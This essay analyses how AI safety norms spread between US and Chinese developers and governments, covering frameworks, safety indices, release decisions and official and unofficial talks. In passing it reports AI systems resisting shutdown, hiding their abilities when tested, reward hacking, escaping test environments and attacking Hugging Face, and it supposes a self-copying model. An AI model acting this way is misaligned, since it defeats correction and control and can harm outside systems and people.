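Stafford and colleagues find this effect in their race model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version whenever they can if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore leads both states to stop holding back, which raises the overall chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings can cut the risk substantially.

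This objection applies only where fear of an accident is holding someone back. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version they have, in which case any improvement in safety is a gain. The objection also applies more to methods that make a dangerous model somewhat safer than to tests that reveal the danger, although a clean test result can encourage a release.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that subsidizing inputs for safety-conscious developers does not reliably promote safety unless those developers care about it much more than their competitors do.

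### Adoption that nobody can check

The reward from trade encourages real adoption only if customers can tell who has adopted. If they can see only a published policy, a developer can spend 1 on the document and skip the testing. Compared with a genuine adopter, it saves 5 in costs, keeps a lead worth 8 and gives up safety worth 10, so it ends up 3 better off. If a faker who is caught loses only the reward, inspectors have to catch more than 60 per cent of fakers to make genuine adoption the better choice. Labour laws spread faster than labour practices for much the same reason. A developer that adopts because the tests have become cheap, or because it now takes the danger seriously, is protecting itself and has no reason to fake.

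Agreements to adopt together also depend on checking. Suppose each developer will drop the measure on learning that the other has cheated, which leaves both with 0. Honest adoption is worth 4 and undetected cheating 8, so cheating has no advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches a half. When accidents harm both sides, honest adoption is worth 14 and undetected cheating 18, so a chance of about 22 per cent is enough. Imperfect inspection is therefore more useful when the danger is shared, even though the original inequality is unchanged.

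Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a harder case, in which two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Both advance if there is no monitoring, but a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter one.

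But the time available shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. At the beginning, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly, but after two years it would need under 6. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If they also commit to matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32.

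Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, but inspectors may also learn secrets. Fear of espionage helped to end the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. A government with that fear will consider being inspected a much greater burden than funding the inspectors.

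## What AI developers in China and the United States have adopted

A developer can publish a safety policy and skip the tests, so signed commitments and published frameworks are weaker evidence of adoption than a decision to weaken, delay or withhold a model for safety reasons. American and Chinese developers have both produced many documents but made few such decisions.

### How safety frameworks spread

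METR, an American organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed in 2023 that developers decide in advance how they would keep the risks from their models acceptable. Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI was next. Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the thresholds in its framework "critical capability levels."

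Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen signatories named in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had done so by late 2025, judging by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta published its first framework and Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in the month of the Paris summit, so the deadline probably had some effect.

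Legal requirements have since become another motive for adopting safety norms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the terms "systemic risk", from the European Union's AI Act, and "critical safety incidents", from a 2025 California law. The European Union has thus influenced an American company's document, much as Bradford would expect.

The documents vary a good deal in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored each developer's framework against a long list of criteria, and the median score was 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of the companies could have improved a lot just by imitating one another.

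Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. METR lists no framework from any of the three. Zhipu still had none by June 2026, the cut-off for evidence in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

Foreign contact explains why Zhipu signed the pledge, since the British and South Korean governments organized it and no Chinese rule called for it. But that contact did not lead Zhipu to produce the framework it had promised. Signing placed Zhipu alongside Google and OpenAI, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. Any commercial benefit Zhipu hoped to gain by signing also became less likely in January 2025, when the US government added it to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology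 to listed companies. Zhipu's being Chinese probably does not fully explain the failure, because the French company Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and a research institute in Abu Dhabi had not kept the promise either.

### Chinese commitments in borrowed words

In December 2024 Chinese companies made a similar pledge at home, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, ByteDance's cloud business and DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found distinctive similarities with the Seoul text. Both sets of companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to make part of the organization responsible for safety.

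The Chinese commitments came seven months after Seoul, and their similar wording suggests that the drafters worked from the Seoul text. They seem to have taken the parts that were easiest to accept. Carnegie's list of similarities does not include a published framework with thresholds. The last Chinese commitment is to research the risks of new applications, and it covers bias and discrimination as well as "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

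The drafters also put the borrowed wording under a Chinese label. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a possible reason in May 2026. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar attitude among Japan's elites after 1868.

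Following through on these commitments has been harder. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the closest Chinese counterpart to an American framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with results from tests that built on foreign methods. Its partner was Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign researchers together. Research exchange contributed more to this step than to any other Chinese step, because one of the two partners exists largely to encourage it. The laboratory also depends less than DeepSeek or Moonshot on being first to market, so it loses less of a lead by testing carefully.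 Its framework does not bind those companies.

### The state's own warnings

Chinese companies have published little about severe risks, but the Chinese state has published a great deal. The standards committee TC260, under the Cyberspace Administration, has issued a national AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the framework is not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law.

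The warnings about losing control of AI have become sharper with each version:

- In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control.
- In 2025 they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts. They also sorted risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.
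- In 2026 they described self-improvement as something already under way. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they call for vigilance about whether the technology will develop beyond human foresight and control.

American diplomacy is unlikely to have caused the Chinese warnings, which grew stronger during the two years after May 2024, when the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk. The committee published the third version on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump, but it had also published the first two in September.

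Much of the language also has domestic roots. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) traces Beijing's habit of pairing development with security to a 2014 speech by Xi. The third version names innovation and development as the first priority and counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easier to put such different dangers in one list. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the official idea of safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

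But the drafters do rely on foreign evidence about how models behave. A box in the third version describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. The shutdown case closely resembles an experiment that the American group Palisade Research ran on an OpenAI model in 2025. The break-in resembles one at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. So published research and news from abroad probably helped convince Chinese regulators that the danger is real, as workshops on the attacks of 2001 had convinced Chinese nuclear specialists of the threat of terrorism.

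Some Chinese rules bind companies. Since 2023, a developer has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. These requirements mostly concern content. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault, but that under an official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers. This gives developers of autonomous agents a financial reason to test them.

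State bodies also test models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under China's industry ministry extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the think tank inviting companies to register. Chinese developers may therefore do more testing than they publish.

The Chinese government fears American models as well as Chinese ones. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. That fear gives Beijing a motive to strengthen its defences, but not necessarily to restrain its own developers.

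### How the developers score

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most detailed comparison of the two countries' companies. Seven outside experts looked at 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table shows each company's overall score and its scores in three of the six areas.

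| Developer | Overall score | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Zhipu (China) | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
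| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies scored 1.78 on average and the three Chinese companies 0.74. The American companies' scores differ from one another by more than the gap between those averages, and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. The gap is widest where the experts relied on what companies publish about their tests and policies. It is narrower for current harms, where the experts mainly judged how models do on safety benchmarks and what harm the models have caused. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. Domestic content rules may have helped, although DeepSeek faces the same rules and did worse.

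The institute acknowledges that its index relies mostly on public information and so cannot reliably tell a company that tests in private from one that does not test. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer its survey. The indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks by disagreeing with the institute about policy. The institute tried to reduce bias by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation. The experts concluded that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect that regulation rather than independent leadership on safety.

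Chinese developers look worse when judged by the safety test results they publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. Nine is very few, even though the count includes years when hardly any developer anywhere published such results and probably lowers the percentage by giving minor models the same weight as flagships.

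The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's yearly *State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports later Concordia counts of about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The totals depend on which papers Concordia considers relevant, and AI research in general has also grown fast. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the growth is weak evidence of what companies do before a release. However, researchers who already know the subject would make it easier for a Chinese company to start safety testing.

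### Promises that depend on rivals

The early American frameworks included a promise to pause if a model became too dangerous to handle, which was a harder commitment than testing. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors.

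*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, gives a more favourable account of Anthropic's change, pointing out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and added regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. GovAI worried that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, but came to see the update more positively overall. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same, so comparison with rivals can raise its standards as well as lower them.

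These clauses make sense for companies that lose ground by being careful alone. Under them, if Chinese laboratories release powerful models without similar protections, American companies can cite those releases as a reason to relax their own safeguards. A Chinese company that visibly followed a strong framework would weaken that excuse.

Before the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but only if several well-resourced companies in both China and the United States stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook", and Trump denounced efforts to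 constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. Both governments rejected the proposal partly because each suspected that the other side would gain.

Anthropic then acted without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its methods for keeping models under control. The step was costly, and no rival had matched it in advance. A week later, it was too early to tell from other companies' training schedules whether any would follow. If none does, the delay will test Anthropic's commitment, since its framework now allows it to take competitors into account.

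### Releases that safety changed

The clearest American case of a changed release is Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to it, and in June 2026 publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 too, on national security grounds.

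There are similar signs in China, mostly from 2026. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October it reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. ByteDance's new department may change little, and DeepSeek has a commercial reason for its work, because customers don't want a coding agent that only appears to finish the job.

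The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI went furthest. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and it cannot recall or update downloaded weights. Leaving a skill out of training is therefore one of the few safeguards that might survive publication. But the curbs were only partial, since K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

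Domestic regulation is one likely cause. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot cannot have filtered its data and trained two versions of the model in a week, so it must have decided to do so before the draft appeared. It may have known or guessed what was coming, and the company and regulators may also have been reacting to the same events.

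Foreign pressure had also been growing. In July an American official accused Moonshot of using American models on a large scale to train its own, and the treasury secretary said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Removing hacking data makes the model harder to portray as a threat, though it doesn't answer the accusation of copying. In August researchers reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had got around the controls of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Moonshot also competes with American companies for customers who want cheap models they can run themselves, and those customers may avoid a model their governments regard as a hacking tool.

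These explanations all concern interest or reputation and predict the same behaviour, so timing and wording cannot show how much each one mattered. Specialists also disagree about the regulators' motives. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* was unsure whether the discussion of export controls came from concern about AI's dangers or from fear of losing Chinese know-how. The evidence would be stronger if Moonshot kept removing the data after Beijing dropped the controls and American threats faded.

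Moonshot explained its restraint by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on what other developers do. If a rival publishes a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot could release an equally capable one and still stay within that aim.

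## Official and unofficial AI talks between the United States and China

A limit like the one Moonshot set on hacking ability would be easier to keep if both governments imposed it on every developer. American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024, and scientists from the two countries began meeting some months earlier. So far the official talks have mostly affected the two governments' public statements, and there is little evidence that they have changed what any developer or army does.

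### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the session a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

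The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw it as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk. The Chinese delegates protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, chiefly the export controls on chips, which American officials had said beforehand were not up for negotiation. The delegates issued no joint statement and never met again. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

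In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a new public commitment for China, while the United States had published the same policy in 2022. Less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, an American arms control official had asked China and Russia to match existing declarations by the United States, Britain and France, and China did so at Lima.

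The Lima statement probably changed no weapon system. China had shown no sign of planning to let software decide on a launch, and the Communist Party guards its control of the army so closely that it has its own reasons not to delegate that decision. Outsiders also can't verify compliance, because no instrument can detect from outside what authority a computer has in a command post. Still, the statement required little of either country and set a precedent. In July 2026 Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

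### From Beijing to Washington

The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped to run it both lapsed when the Trump administration took office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of the main Chinese advocates of talks, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers could go more than two years without an official dialogue.

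Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. He said that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In July the two sides had still not settled the attendees, location or agenda, according to Quartz (2026). China expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. It now wanted technical engagement rather than political talks, although it had earlier sent diplomats to meet technical experts in Geneva.

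Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Then relations got worse. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

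Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed off the agenda and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for dangers such as runaway AI agents and non-state groups. In the same interview, summarized in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blamed OpenAI's management for the July break-in at Hugging Face and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

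Each country sent its chief trade negotiator, so the delegations now matched. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the trade consultations. But neither negotiator runs a body that tests models, so the technical discussion Beijing had asked for would have to wait for other officials.

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. On 24 September Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks at the White House that day suggested otherwise. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs.

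When the visit ended, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit overall, though the analysts it quoted valued the working-level contacts. The two militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

### Two accounts of the same deal

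The September texts are short and nearly identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. The two governments' accounts differ more in what each has added since, particularly after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
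| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects the two sides to share methods | Absent from the September summary |
| AI in military decisions | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans must take part | Absent from the report of the Shenzhen meeting |

The talks are called a "super intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the ordinary term. The new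 name is harmless as long as everyone understands that the talks cover today's systems as well as some future one.

Testing matters far more than the other items on the list because it is the only one that is itself a safety norm for developers. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing models and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may have been describing an American hope, or something Beijing had accepted but preferred not to publicize. The idea has support in China, where one scholar proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation after the May summit, along with joint exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. AI Safety in China reports that she thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and wanted narrow topics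 where both sides clearly share the risk.

The military claim is the least certain because Bessent described the agreement's scope inconsistently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Shenzhen, he told CNBC the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he then spoke of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. Only the first wording would apply to a drone that picks its own target.

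Xi was more general in Shenzhen. He wanted the two countries to guard together against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China had already called for AI to always remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. That initiative is one of the official texts used in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Beijing therefore held its position on human control before Geneva and did not learn it from the talks.

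Trump's language changed. In September he wanted no guardrails, but in Shenzhen he told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", although he and Xi had not discussed what that meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on the same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Xi's urging may have had some effect. But Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress in an election in which candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, which seems at least as good an explanation.

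### The exchange due in November

In September Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, around the time of the November summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi talked there for about an hour. Neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Bessent's interview after it mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. In a Caixin opinion article of 24 November on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for that month.

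Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session. The exchange may also have been postponed to mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Whichever happened, the two governments had published no agreed testing method or rules for the channel more than eight weeks after they announced it.

Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He adds that an idea now written into American policy is an obstacle.

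### What an alert would require

The announcement left the basic design of the channel open. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

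The threshold matters because a government's reasons to send an alert differ from case to case. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, self-interest would be enough for Washington to tell Beijing at once that nobody had ordered the intrusion, since a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack. The Chinese scholar who proposed narrow topics gave this danger as one of her reasons.

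Suppose a model copies itself around its developer's network and the staff contain it. A warning would help the other country's developers look for the same fault, but it would also reveal a security failure, and perhaps how capable the model is, to the rival with the most to gain from knowing. Without a rule requiring an alert, the other country would probably not be told, though these are the incidents that other developers could learn most from before anyone gets hurt.

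A government can also pass on only what it knows. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours, but it is less clear that a model escaping its controls inside a laboratory would count as one. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke to Lim and Kok, pointed out that the companies have no part in the arrangement.

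Hotlines between the two countries have been unreliable in past crises. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two ministries had had a direct line since 2008. Chinese leaders have sometimes treated taking a call as a favour they can withhold. A channel between technical staff, with an agreed list of incidents, might avoid this problem because answering would carry less political meaning.

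Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, makes a similar point in its favour. He told Lim and Kok that the system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He wants named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. All of these would be easy to verify, so they would be a fair test of whether the September agreement has changed anything.

### The scientists' dialogues

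Unofficial meetings have produced much more specific texts. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Its early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. At Ditchley they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which none of those developers had promised to do.

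The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines. In short, no AI system should

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four lines.

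In Venice that September, the scientists proposed that countries prepare for emergencies together, through national authorities that would register models and agree on warning signs. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and governments to set red lines that others can verify.

Several of the Chinese signatories in Beijing had influence at home. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, and Zhang Peng was chief executive of Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments two months later. TC260's warnings about losing control of AI, which began that September, overlap with the first two red lines. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework sorted its test results by red and yellow lines.

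This is the best evidence of a path from the scientists into policy, but it is circumstantial. Self-copying AI was a common worry among researchers by 2024, and Chinese officials have long used "red line" for many kinds of limits. Zhipu did not keep its Seoul promise, so its signature on the scientists' statement may show only that its chief executive was willing to sign such statements. The dialogue was a nearly ideal setting for persuasion by Johnston's criteria, but the organizers invited people who already took the danger seriously, so few participants may have needed persuading. Most of the Western signatories were academics with no say over what an American laboratory releases.

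Other unofficial channels include people closer to power. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of another series, in which former officials, scholars and people from industry spent four days in Beijing discussing semiconductors and other subjects off the record. (Track II talks are between people who do not represent their governments.) These groups can supply wording when governments want it at short notice. Chinese experts suggested building on the Lima nuclear statement after the May 2026 summit, and by November Bessent was claiming a broader version of it. Nobody has shown that the suggestion led to Bessent's claim, and an American official hoping to report a success could easily have thought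 of it on his own.

### Delay, concessions and information

American critics of talks with Beijing have long argued that China uses them to buy time. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, popularized the phrase "zombie engagement" for what he saw as a habit of putting off tough measures to keep meetings going. The Geneva talks gave this view some support, since the Chinese delegates pressed for relief from export controls. Chinese critics fault Washington instead. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen summit, accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

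Washington did not go easy on China to protect the talks in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that they were not winning concessions for Beijing. It accused six Chinese firms of theft twelve days before the New York meeting, kept chips out of the discussion, and on 16 November tightened access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met three days later. The proposals to trade chips for safety commitments remain separate from this dialogue.

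The criticism that talks cause delay has more merit, since the first meeting took four months to arrange and the channel's rules are unfinished. But talks delay action only if a government would otherwise have acted, and in September Trump wanted no new limits on AI. The criticism would be stronger if officials cited the dialogue as a reason to hold back domestic rules.

Defenders of the talks rely least on the hope of changing China's views. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is plausible, though Chinese officials learn about American systems in the same meetings, and whichever side is behind probably learns more. *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center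 for International Security and Strategy, suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. This works only if the other side answers, as the missed calls of 1999 and 2023 show.

Disputes over other issues could also disrupt the dialogue. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. The new channel began inside the trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If Beijing does see AI talks as it once saw climate talks, the precedent is discouraging. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Nothing in the September texts guarantees that the incident channel would stay open through such a dispute.

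## Trade in chips and models, and exchange between researchers

Chinese officials used the 2024 Geneva talks to protest American chip export controls, and in 2026 the US government kept chips out of the new dialogue. Trade in chips and models continues outside the talks, and so does joint research. A developer might adopt a safety norm because a supplier or customer insists on it, or because colleagues abroad show it how to run the tests.

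### The case for selling chips and the case against

Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their country's AI development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Washington therefore has something China wants. Supporters of chip sales want to keep Chinese developers on American hardware because a customer that depends on a supplier has reason to listen to it. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, said that selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

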